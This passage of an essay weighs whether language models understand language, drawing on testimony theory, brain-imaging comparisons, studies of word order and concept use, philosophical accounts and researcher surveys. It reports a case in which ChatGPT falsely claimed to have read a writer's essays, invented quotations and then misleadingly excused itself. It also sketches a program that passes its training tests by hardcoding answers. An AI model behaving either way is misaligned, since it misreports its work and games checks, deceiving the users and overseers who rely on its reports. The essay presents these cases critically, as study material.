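Yiu and colleagues distinguish transmission, which means passing on what others say and do as faithfully as possible, from truth-seeking, which means revising your beliefs when the world turns out differently. Children do both. They will copy every step of an adult's demonstration, including steps that achieve nothing, and they tend to believe what people tell them until something directly contradicts it. But they also experiment. Yiu and colleagues class language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies for transmission. They object to the word "hallucinate" because it suggests that a model otherwise distinguishes true from false.

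In *From task structures to world models* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul draw a different distinction, between instrumental and worldly knowledge. They credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to do certain things, such as summarise a document or answer a question. People also have *worldly knowledge*, which involves an internal model of how things are. If two programs give good directions around Paris, one from a long list of routes and the other from something like a map, both have instrumental knowledge. Only the second has some worldly knowledge as well, so it can work out another route when a street closes. Yildirim and Paul think a language model could acquire worldly knowledge by degrees, depending on how much its tasks require. Othello-GPT's model of the board looks like a small example.

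An obvious reply to Yiu and colleagues is that people get most of what they know from other people. Few have checked that the Earth goes round the Sun, and everyone learns their date of birth from someone else. Philosophers disagree about why beliefs like these count as knowledge. David Hume thought we are right to trust testimony because we have found by experience that it is usually true. Thomas Reid, his contemporary, thought we may trust it by default, as a child must before she can check anything.

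Being told can be enough if Reid is right. If Hume is right, a person must check, but only enough to learn whom to believe. Someone who has often been told that the soup is hot, and then burned her tongue, has some reason to believe the same people about Antarctica. The 16-month-olds who pointed less when an adult had misnamed familiar things seem to have already been judging whom to believe. A text-only model can compare reports only with other reports. Agreement among reports is some evidence, since independent witnesses rarely invent the same story, but people also copy one another's mistakes, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

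On Hume's view, a person with no contact with the world would have little reason to believe anything. She might still understand claims about the world. Anyone can understand the sentence about the Great Wall without knowing whether it is true, and historians understand claims that no surviving evidence could settle. In the early twentieth century, some philosophers held that the meaning of a factual statement is the way one would verify it, but few accept that now, partly because of such cases. A more modest requirement is that a speaker should have some idea of what would count against a statement. A model could meet this requirement without measuring anything itself, because text contains a lot of this information, such as how to test a soup's temperature and what to conclude if the thermometer reads 20 degrees.

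### What code, tools and robots can correct

The other reply is that models are no longer cut off from correction. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks corrects them during training, and tools can expose their errors while they work. An agent may write a function, run it, get an error message, change one line and run it again. This is a cycle of prediction, action and correction, although it takes place inside a computer.

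In January 2024 Clark wrote that generative models had no practical way to intervene in the world, and so could not test or improve their own models of it. This no longer describes agents that run code or control robots, a change Clark foresaw. He thought that systems which sent responses out into the world and adjusted to their effects, as some advertising algorithms already did, would come closer to the grip people have on it. In *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and Friston agree that such learning doesn't always need a body. They imagine a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. They also think that interaction could take a system beyond what people already know, whereas a system confined to human data may reach a limit.

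How much this helps depends on what a sentence is about.

| Statement | What could correct a model | What could correct a person |
|---|---|---|
| "This function returns the largest number in a list" | running the function | running the function |
| "The last train leaves at 11.40" | the railway's website | the website, or an empty platform |
| "This chair will hold you" | a robot's attempt, or a user's report | sitting on it |
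| "He was hurt by what you said" | his reply, if he is the one typing | his face, his voice or his reply |
| "Caesar crossed the Rubicon in January" | other texts | other texts |
| "Breaking that promise was wrong" | other people's arguments | other people's arguments, and her own sense of guilt |

Automatic checks work best in programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can determine the answer itself. Most of what people talk about is further down the table. An agent that looks up a train time gets more testimony, though from a source well placed to know. Checking claims about chairs and soup takes a robot, an instrument or a person willing to say what happened. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston ask whether a book about carpentry would enable an AI to know how to make a chair. Running code does not bring it any closer to that. The three authors also expect learning in physical settings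 to be slow and expensive, because the world is noisy and machines wear out.

Even where a check exists, it covers only what somebody thought to test. Suppose a function is meant to sort any list, and its developers test it on three lists. A program that just returned the three correct answers would pass. Training would reward it as much as a function that sorted any list, even though the statement "this function sorts lists" would be false. More tests make this harder, but a program can still pass them all and be wrong on other lists.

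The last two rows of the table count against making checking a condition of understanding. People can hardly verify a date in Roman history better than a model can, and it is unclear what verifying a moral claim would involve, yet people understand both. Models do differ from people in the middle rows, which contain much of what a small child first learns to say. A model trained on code can discover that a manual described a function wrongly, so it has the kind of evidence Hume wanted for deciding which manuals to trust. It has no such evidence about soup unless someone gives it a thermometer or tells it how the soup tasted.

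## Do people and models process sentences in the same way?

People hear a sentence one word at a time and soon forget the exact wording, while a language model passes the words through dozens of layers of arithmetic and keeps all of them available. People and models also learn language very differently, but they could still end up processing sentences in similar ways. Neuroscientists have looked for similarities by comparing the internal states of models with recordings of people's brain activity.

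### How to compare a model with a brain

One method tries to predict brain activity from a model's vectors. People read or listen in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers run the model on the same sentences and save a vector x for each one. For every voxel, they then fit a formula

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

choosing the weights w that make Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw² as small as possible, where y is the measured activity and ŷ the prediction. The λ term keeps the weights small, which makes the formula less likely to fit noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on sentences that the researchers left out of the fitting.

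The other method compares patterns of similarity, as in the studies of colour words, but tests whether sentences with similar vectors in the model also produce similar brain activity. A model that only averaged the vectors of the words would give "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same vector.

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Fitting weights lets researchers use only the parts of a vector that help, whereas a similarity comparison uses the whole vector. A model could therefore fail the similarity test even though its vectors contain the right information, if that information has little effect on the vectors as a whole.

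### Evidence that they are alike

Models and brains seem to build up meaning in a similar order. The neuroscientist Ariel Goldstein and his colleagues found that the brain's early responses to a word best matched a model's early layers, and the brain's later responses matched deeper layers. The pattern was especially clear in language regions such as Broca's area, according to BFHU's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*.

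Brains also respond to how predictable a word is. For *The predictive brain*, Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical and magnetic brain activity from 29 people listening to an audiobook, and found that the brain's expectations corresponded to a language model's probabilities. Predictable words produced weaker responses than unexpected ones, according to Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles*.

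In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) conclude from results like these that brains and models may have converged on the same kind of solution. Both spread information about sound, grammar and meaning across many simple units, and both may learn from patterns of use without explicit rules. For example, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" or "bananas" but not "he drove her sad", while "he made her" can go with any of these. No tidy rule covers this, but a learner can pick it up by absorbing the whole pattern of use.

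Text-only models can predict how the brain responds to pictures. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from eight people looking at photographs, including 906 that all eight saw. They gave captions of these photographs to five text-only models and used the resulting vectors to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. With captions written by people, one of the best models reached correlations of about 0.29 to 0.34. Longer captions written by other AI models raised this slightly, to between 0.31 and 0.37. Vectors from vision models, which were given the photographs themselves, were only marginally better predictors.

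The best text models in this study had further training on tasks such as judging whether two texts mean the same thing. They beat GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, which predict the next token. So the similarity between models and people may come more from training on meaning than from next-token prediction.

### Why a match can mislead

The picture study also shows why a good match does not prove a shared mechanism. The people in the scanner saw only photographs, and the models received only captions. Recognising a face and reading the words "a smiling woman" are different processes, but both produce information about what is in the picture, which is enough for one to predict the other.

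Researchers had found that when people listen to natural speech, a model's vector for a word can predict their brain activity from before the word begins. This looked like evidence that listeners had already anticipated the word. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, published in eLife in 2026, offers a simpler explanation, which is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. In "pine tree", the vector for "tree" contains information about "pine", which the listener is hearing just before "tree" begins, so the vector could predict the brain's response even if the brain anticipated nothing.

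Much of the match between models and brain activity may come from individual words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, cite studies in which untrained transformers also predicted brain activity well, and others in which shuffling a sentence's words reduced the match only modestly. They therefore designed an experiment in which knowing the words would not be enough.

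### Who did what to whom

Fodor and colleagues wrote six sets of 18 sentences. One set started from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or changed a word, and others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all 108 sentences four times each in a powerful scanner, answering occasional questions to show they were paying attention. Another 502 people rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

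The researchers compared the brain recordings with four ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averaged the vectors of its words. Another used five transformers, including BERT-style models and an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and averaged their results. A third drew a graph of how the parts of the sentence related to each other. The last sorted the words by role, such as who acted and who was affected, and compared actors with actors and so on. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same set, using the brain's language regions:

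| Representation | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Words sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative figure means that pairs the model treated as similar tended to produce dissimilar brain activity. The simple average of the words did worst because swapping the cameraman and the director barely changes the words. The transformers did better, but still treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Over all 5,778 pairs, most of which had few words in common, the transformers did no better than the simple average, so testing only ordinary sentences would not have revealed the problem.

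This is good evidence that those models' vectors are organised differently from activity in the brain, but much weaker evidence that the models fail to represent who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than any method in the table achieved. The method that sorted words by role also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. Fodor and colleagues say that transformers can represent this information, but conclude that these models don't combine it into a sentence's meaning as the brain does.

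People's ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain activity, so a model could agree perfectly with people about what the sentences mean and still do badly on the brain measure. The researchers suspect that the mismatch is partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, looked for the same information inside four models that had only been pretrained: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They started with 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author". In all four models, the vector for this sentence was closer to the vector for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer". The 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive version to be more similar.

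The researchers then wrote 1,200 sentences using 12 constructions, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and trained a classifier to tell from the vectors whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. On constructions it had not trained on, its accuracy was usually below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the separate components of BERT's attention, called heads, held the information quite reliably, but it had little influence on BERT's vector for the sentence. A classifier using the best head was right 79 per cent of the time.

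A model that confused the lawyer with the author would have misunderstood the sentence. If it only represents the difference less prominently than people do, it processes the sentence differently but still understands it, unless this leads to mistakes.

### Predicting within a phrase

People seem to predict what comes next more closely within a phrase than across a phrase boundary. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025) reports three experiments with Mandarin speakers, 17 in one and 19 in each of the others, that recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. Zou and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning. Surprisal is the error score from pretraining, −log P(morpheme | text so far), so it is high when a morpheme is unexpected.

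The brain's response followed surprisal significantly more closely within a phrase than at the start of a new one. In "the old car needed new tyres", for example, the match would be closer at "car" than at "needed". The effect also depended on how certain the phrase boundary was. The researchers found the same pattern in recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to English stories. The Frankfurt neuroscience institute where Zou works describes the result as a compromise between good prediction and limited working memory (ESI, 2026).

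Zou and colleagues used GPT-2 as a point of comparison for the brain and did not test whether it represents phrases. *Beyond Big Data* (2026), a critique of language models in The India Forum, nevertheless takes their study to show that people build structure first and predict within it, while models predict evenly along a string of words without first building structure. In a separate study, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans* (2025), people and language models saw one example of words being deleted from a sentence and then had to delete words from another. Both tended to delete a whole phrase, in English and in Chinese.

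When Zou and colleagues let people guess the next morpheme without time pressure, their guesses matched GPT-2's about as well at the start of a phrase as inside one. People can therefore predict across a phrase boundary, but their brains appear to do so less at the speed of speech. The boundary doesn't make people understand a sentence less, so this difference is in how they reach its meaning. Tavano and Iaia (2026), in *Local Syntactic Structure Emerges in Predictive Neural Decoding*, found a related difference in recordings from 25 people. The people's grammatical predictions drew on nearby words, while language models also drew on more distant ones.

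### Models that predict too well

Until about 2022, the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisal explained how long people took to read each word. Since then the relationship has reversed. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) attributes this to models now remembering far more than readers do. A model easily predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it. A model can also recall the exact wording of a passage from thousands of words earlier.

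The same memory helps models with grammar. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt. They also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, because they first read "the old man" as a phrase. Judging by the probabilities they assign to words, models have much less difficulty with both sentences. This is a real difference in processing, but it would be odd to treat having less difficulty as evidence against understanding.

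Oh and Linzen's finding seems to conflict with evidence Nastase and colleagues cite that larger models match brain activity better. But reading studies use a model's final probabilities, while many brain studies use its internal vectors. A larger model's vectors may give a formula fitted to brain activity more information to use, even as the model's predictions become less like a reader's.

A model's errors can also mislead when people make the same ones. *Beyond Big Data* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, accepted the nonsensical sentence "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". This mistake is a poor example of how models differ from people, because people tend to accept such sentences too, at least at first, which is why psycholinguists study them.

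### Languages no child could learn

Chomsky and others hold that children are born able to learn only certain kinds of language. Grammatical rules in human languages depend on phrases. To turn "The boy who is running is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, rather than the first. On this view, a language in which "not" always came after the third word would be impossible for children to learn, because its rule depends on counting words.

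The linguist Andrea Moro and his colleagues scanned people's brains while teaching them invented rules, both possible and impossible. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the impossible rules suppressed activity in a network that includes Broca's area. *Beyond Big Data* adds that regions associated with general problem-solving became active instead. If language models learned both kinds of rule equally well, they would lack a restriction that people have.

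The question also affects what a model's success can tell us about English. Some critics compare neural networks to the epicycles Ptolemy used to predict the planets' movements. He could have fitted any path by adding enough circles, so a good fit revealed little about how planets move. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject the comparison and argue that models learn real grammatical structure. GPT-2, for instance, nearly always gives "are" a higher relative probability than "is" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

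In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on English and altered versions of it, and reported that the models learned English better than the altered versions. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the biggest difference came from a version that randomly shuffled the words in each sentence, which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers says isn't a language at all. They say the versions with some structure showed little or no difference, and that the complexity of the altered rules could explain any difference. They also cite later work by Luo and colleagues (2024) and Ziv and colleagues (2025), in which models did about as well on English written backwards as on normal English.

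These results may fit together. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* argues that human languages keep words that help predict each other close together, which makes the next word easier to predict, and that neural networks struggle with languages that lack this property. Shuffling a sentence separates such words, while reversing it keeps every pair the same distance apart. A learner that relied only on the closeness of these words would therefore find shuffled English hard and backward English easy, which is roughly what the experiments found.

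On this reading, models share the human preference for keeping related words close but may lack the one for rules based on phrases. If a model preferred all the languages that children can learn, that would suggest a general learner can acquire such preferences without an inborn grammar. If it had no such preference, it would be a poor model of how children learn. Neither result would show whether the model understands the English it has learned. For example, a person who worked out the third-word rule as a puzzle would still know what "not" meant.

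### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A different kind of failure does concern meaning. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they could define. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme. Asked about its choice, it correctly said that the word did not fit the rhyme.

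The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it or edit a text into one.

Exams can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. A student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, for example, can almost certainly spot a rhyme. If a model's misunderstandings follow no such pattern, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept. If, as one theory holds, a concept's meaning lies partly in the inferences it permits, a model that can explain ABAB but can't produce a word that rhymes lacks part of the concept. Rhyme is hard for a model that learned from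 spelling, but learning from spelling would not explain similar failures in game theory.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the 40 per cent figure does not show how often current models fail in this way. Current models can apply the mathematical concepts they define. Their computer-checked proofs use definitions correctly through long chains of steps, and the checking program would reject a proof that misapplied one. No such program exists for checking a poem or an example of a psychological bias, and models that succeed in mathematics may still apply the concepts involved less reliably than they define them.

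## Does learning language differently mean not understanding it?

During pretraining, a text-only model learns language without choosing what to explore, touching anything or checking whether a sentence is true. Concluding from this that it does not understand language assumes that understanding depends on doing these things. "Depends" can mean several things, and the conclusion follows from only one of them.

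### Part, cause or evidence

Measles illustrates the difference between what a condition is, what causes it and what is evidence of it. Having measles means being infected with a particular virus, so nobody has measles without the virus. People usually catch it from someone who coughs near them, but a laboratory worker who accidentally injected herself with the virus could have measles without anyone coughing on her. A rash is evidence of measles, but a patient can have the disease for days before the rash appears.

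Exploration may cause understanding in children without being part of it. A model might then reach understanding by another route, just as a laboratory worker can catch measles from a needle. Tasting the soup after hearing that it is hot may be only evidence of understanding. A model that can't taste soup would then lack one sign of understanding, and we should look for others. In both cases, what the model lacks can still make it less likely that the model understands, but it proves that the model doesn't understand only if the missing thing is part of understanding.

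Some researchers think that learning language differently does mean not understanding it. Birhane and McGann see speaking as something a living body does to sustain its way of life. In Barsalou's theory, replaying experience is a large part of knowing what a word means, and Pezzulo and his colleagues think genuine understanding requires intervening in the world. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject Yildirim and Paul's suggestion that language models have instrumental knowledge, partly because it treats models as agents.

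Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) replies that conditions of this kind often describe only how people normally learn. They discuss Bender and Koller's claim that acquiring a language relies on joint attention, which means being aware of what another person is attending to and guessing what they intend to communicate. Even if every child learns this way, something that didn't might still be able to communicate.

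They also discuss Shanahan's claim that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world. They object that many people have beliefs but are too dogmatic to update them properly. This misses Shanahan's point, which is about the ability to update. Even dogmatic people have that ability, since they stop believing a chair is behind them if they try to sit down and find it gone. A better reply they give is that being told something is one way of getting evidence from the world. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT put the chance of red at 99.9 per cent, then at zero when they added that the marble was small.

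### Taking the conditions away

We can test whether understanding requires a condition by imagining someone who lacks it. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a nearby tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy, but it has no learning history. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by its words, because it never learned them in situations that could have given them meaning.

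Many people disagree with Davidson and think Swampman does understand. If he hears that the soup is hot, blows on it and warns the next person, it is hard to say what he has failed to understand. If they are right, understanding doesn't require a learning history, and how a model learned is not enough alone to show that it doesn't understand. If Davidson is right, history matters, but a model also learned its words from people who used them to talk about the world, so critics would have to explain why that is the wrong kind of history. Swampman also has a body and can taste the soup, so we can't use the case to decide whether understanding requires a body or senses.

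Someone who knows a subject only from books has learned about it without experiencing it. A geologist who had only read about the Tianzi mountains in China might understand a description of them better than a tourist who had just visited. But like the scholar who learned Sumerian from clay tablets, the geologist draws on other experience when she reads, because she has climbed other hills.

Cappelen and Dever draw on cases like these to argue that no condition on thinking or speaking can be right if some people who think and speak fail to meet it. This principle is a good test for one condition at a time. But a person can live without either kidney, though not without both. Similarly, a speaker can perhaps do without a normal learning history, most of the senses, or any chance to check what others say, but not without all three. No human case tests that. A text-only model fresh from pretraining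 comes closest to lacking all three, while an agent that runs code and sees whether it works is less similar.

### Understanding as conscious experience

Whether a condition is part of understanding also depends on what understanding is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over what models can do to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

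Searle held that understanding comes from the brain's causal powers, and in later work he tied it to consciousness. He thought that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. On this theory, no current model understands anything just by running its program, regardless of how it learned. Even a robot that had grown up in a family and learned English as a child does wouldn't understand it if the robot were driven only by a program.

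The storm may be the wrong comparison, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them. The question is whether simulating understanding also produces it. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that neural networks have shown Searle to be wrong, since they recognise faces and use language, which Searle had thought were biological abilities. Searle could call these simulations too, and Havlík concedes that there is no clear way to tell real understanding from a perfect imitation of it. Søgaard, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, instead disputes the link between understanding and consciousness. He points out that people understand some language unconsciously, so understanding cannot require awareness of it.

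If Søgaard is right, evidence that a model understands words is not evidence that it has experiences. A model might understand the sentence "The soup burned my tongue" even if nothing could ever hurt it. This distinction matters when people ask whether a model's interests should count morally. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats beliefs and knowledge separately from conscious experience, and urges more caution about attributing experience to models. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their defence of AI minds, much as scientists study what animals believe and want without first settling whether the animals are conscious. Cappelen and Dever do think it would be natural to extend their argument to emotions, and to the claim that things can go better or worse for a model, but they leave the moral consequences for later work.

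### Understanding as a set of abilities

Dennett holds that understanding is built from many smaller abilities and comes in degrees. Functionalists in general identify a mental state by what it does, such as how it leads from a question to an answer, and not by what it is made of. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a functionalist framework in which we specify what it takes to understand something by choosing a range of questions and deciding what counts as a good answer and a good explanation. A nurse and a pharmacologist might then both understand how aspirin works, but by different standards.

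On this theory, current models understand a great deal, but unevenly. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) gives examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 per cent of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest, but could not play noughts and crosses well. A year later GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on that contest but less than 75 per cent on one for third- and fourth-graders. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these particular gaps may have closed.

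Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, thinks the way models learn explains the pattern. Brains start with an ability to model the world and choose actions, and children later add language. Developers of language models start by training them to predict patterns and hope the rest will emerge. Even if he is right, human-like learning would be a cause of reliable understanding rather than part of it. We would expect more odd failures from models, but each ability a model does have would still count toward understanding.

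Cappelen and Dever warn against treating such failures as proof that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and invent things, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. An ability theorist can agree and still care about the failures, because they show which abilities are missing. A harder problem for this theory is Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table. The machine has all the right conversational abilities, so most functionalists add that the abilities must come from the right kind of internal process. This makes evidence about models' internal processes relevant, including the mixture of general methods and shortcuts that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

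### Understanding as answering for what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom compares a person who says "That's red" with a parrot trained to squawk the same words whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and can be asked why she thinks it is red. In Brandom's account, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge, and understanding the claim means knowing what it commits you to and what would entitle you to make it.

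Current models do much better than the parrot. They can usually say what follows from a sentence and give reasons for it. It is more doubtful that they are committed to anything, as a case from 2025 shows. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had never written. After she pressed it further, it apologised and said some links were hard to open, which falsely implied that it had read others.

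A person who did this would lose Guinzburg's trust and perhaps their job. ChatGPT produced the words of an apology, but it had nothing to lose, and people could hold only OpenAI to account. Followers of Brandom can say that ChatGPT used the language of commitment without taking on any commitments. Floridi and his colleagues make a similar complaint, that a model adjusts to rewards without treating them as reasons.

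The problem with this theory is that it makes understanding depend partly on how others treat the speaker. Suppose a country passed a law under which software agents could sign contracts and lose their licences for lying. If answerability were only a matter of social standing, unchanged models would begin to understand their promises on the day the law took effect. A follower of Brandom could require that the agent also keep track of its commitments and act on them. That is more plausible, but it brings the theory much closer to the one about abilities.

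### More than one kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, doubt that understanding is a single thing. In their account, people understand through concepts, compact mental models of things and their causes. These need little data and let a person work out what would happen in a new situation. Language models instead draw on enormous numbers of correlations. They suggest that when such correlations let a system predict extraordinarily well, as AlphaFold does with protein structures, we might call the result a new form of understanding.

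They expect each kind to suit different problems. Statistical models should do best where there is a huge store of recorded knowledge, and people where little is known but the causes are clear. "Does it understand?" would then be a bit like "Is it strong?", which has different answers for a weightlifter and a bridge. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, similarly holds that models learn language in a radically different way from children but may understand it "in their own ways".

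Mitchell and Krakauer wrote before models could do research mathematics, and their contrast between concepts and correlations now looks too sharp, since researchers have found general methods as well as shortcuts in some networks. But accepting several kinds of understanding risks counting anything that works as one of them. A pocket calculator predicts the results of sums perfectly, and few people would say it has its own way of understanding them. To avoid this, anyone who proposes several kinds has to explain what they have in common. Beckmann and Queloz try to do this by proposing that every kind involves grasping connections.

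### Taking a chatbot's answers at face value

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to start with any of these theories. People can tell that their neighbours understand them without having a theory of understanding, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat ChatGPT differently. They previously looked for a theory that would explain how an AI system's outputs could be about things, in *Making AI Intelligible*, but they now think it is obvious that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, and that a theory of reference has to fit this fact.

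Their argument begins with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then argue that these abilities require others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is also an action, which involves intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with a mind much like ours, though not identical.

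They offer these connections as evidence, not as definitions, and they use this distinction to answer the Chinese Room. If someone finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make him less likely to be the murderer. In the same way, they argue, an imaginary room that gives good answers without understanding shows only that good answers *could* mislead us. They give far more weight to the judgements of hundreds of millions of users.

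The best reply is that we know more about the chatbot than a bare possibility. If we learn that Jones is an actor and the corpse is lying on a film set, the knife stops being good evidence. How much any evidence supports a conclusion depends on how likely it would be if the conclusion were false:

new odds = old odds × P(good answers | understands) / P(good answers | does not understand).

Suppose a person who understands has a 0.9 chance of answering a set of questions well, and one who doesn't has a 0.001 chance. Good answers then multiply the odds of understanding by 900. But developers train chatbots on text in which people answer questions. If a chatbot had a 0.6 chance of answering equally well without understanding, good answers would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Nobody knows a chatbot's real chance of answering well without understanding, but it is clearly wrong to use the human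 figure of 0.001.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which the language model BERT scored almost as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argued that people who commit felonies should keep the right to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose it for life. BERT had to decide whether this argument fitted with "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did about as well as guessing.

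People are also poor at noticing this. In the 1960s, many users felt that ELIZA, a program that mostly rearranged their own sentences into questions, was a sympathetic listener. That is evidence against Cappelen and Dever's claim that we almost never mistake a mindless thing for one with a mind. Millions of similar judgements add little support if they all come from the same tendency. Cappelen and Dever also observe that ChatGPT will read over your work and suggest improvements, but Guinzburg could have reported the same thing until she checked the quotations.

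None of this shows that current models don't understand. BERT dates from 2018, and a proof that no one had written before is much harder to explain away than a good guess about car theft. But this defence relies on how hard the task is and on what happens inside the model, whereas Cappelen and Dever say their conclusions don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works.

Useful answers may also be weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Stone and Stojnić discuss the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two awkward dates. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. Stone and Stojnić accept that the names referred to real camps. They argue that the conventions of English gave the words their ordinary meanings, and that this required no mind or intentions in the model. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*,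 Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue instead that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models don't have these. If Stone and Stojnić are right, Klein could get everything he needed from GPT-5 whether or not it understood him.

### How researchers divide

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language technology researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked, among other things, whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and deliberately left "understand" undefined. The published results cover 327 people who had recently written at least two papers in the field, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

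Respondents split almost evenly, and their average guess at the level of agreement, 49 per cent, was close. Agreement was 61 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Europe; it was 58 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women. Americans were overrepresented, so a more balanced sample would probably have agreed less often. Only 36 per cent thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

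*Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a later survey, which asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models can know things.

| Question | Who answered | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a text-only model understand language? (2022) | Language-technology researchers | 51% | 49% |
| Could a multimodal model understand language? (2022) | Language-technology researchers | 67% | 33% |
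| Do models know things now? (2024) | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| Do models know things now? (2024) | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Could models know things in theory? (2024) | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| Could models know things in theory? (2024) | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The 2022 percentages leave out people who took no side, while the 2024 ones include them, so they are not directly comparable. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) asked 303 researchers from several fields about intelligence, and 29 per cent regarded current language systems as intelligent. The 16.2 per cent who saw building intelligent systems as a goal of research were more likely to think so. Neither of the later surveys repeated the question about understanding, and both came before the models that proved long-standing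 conjectures in 2026.
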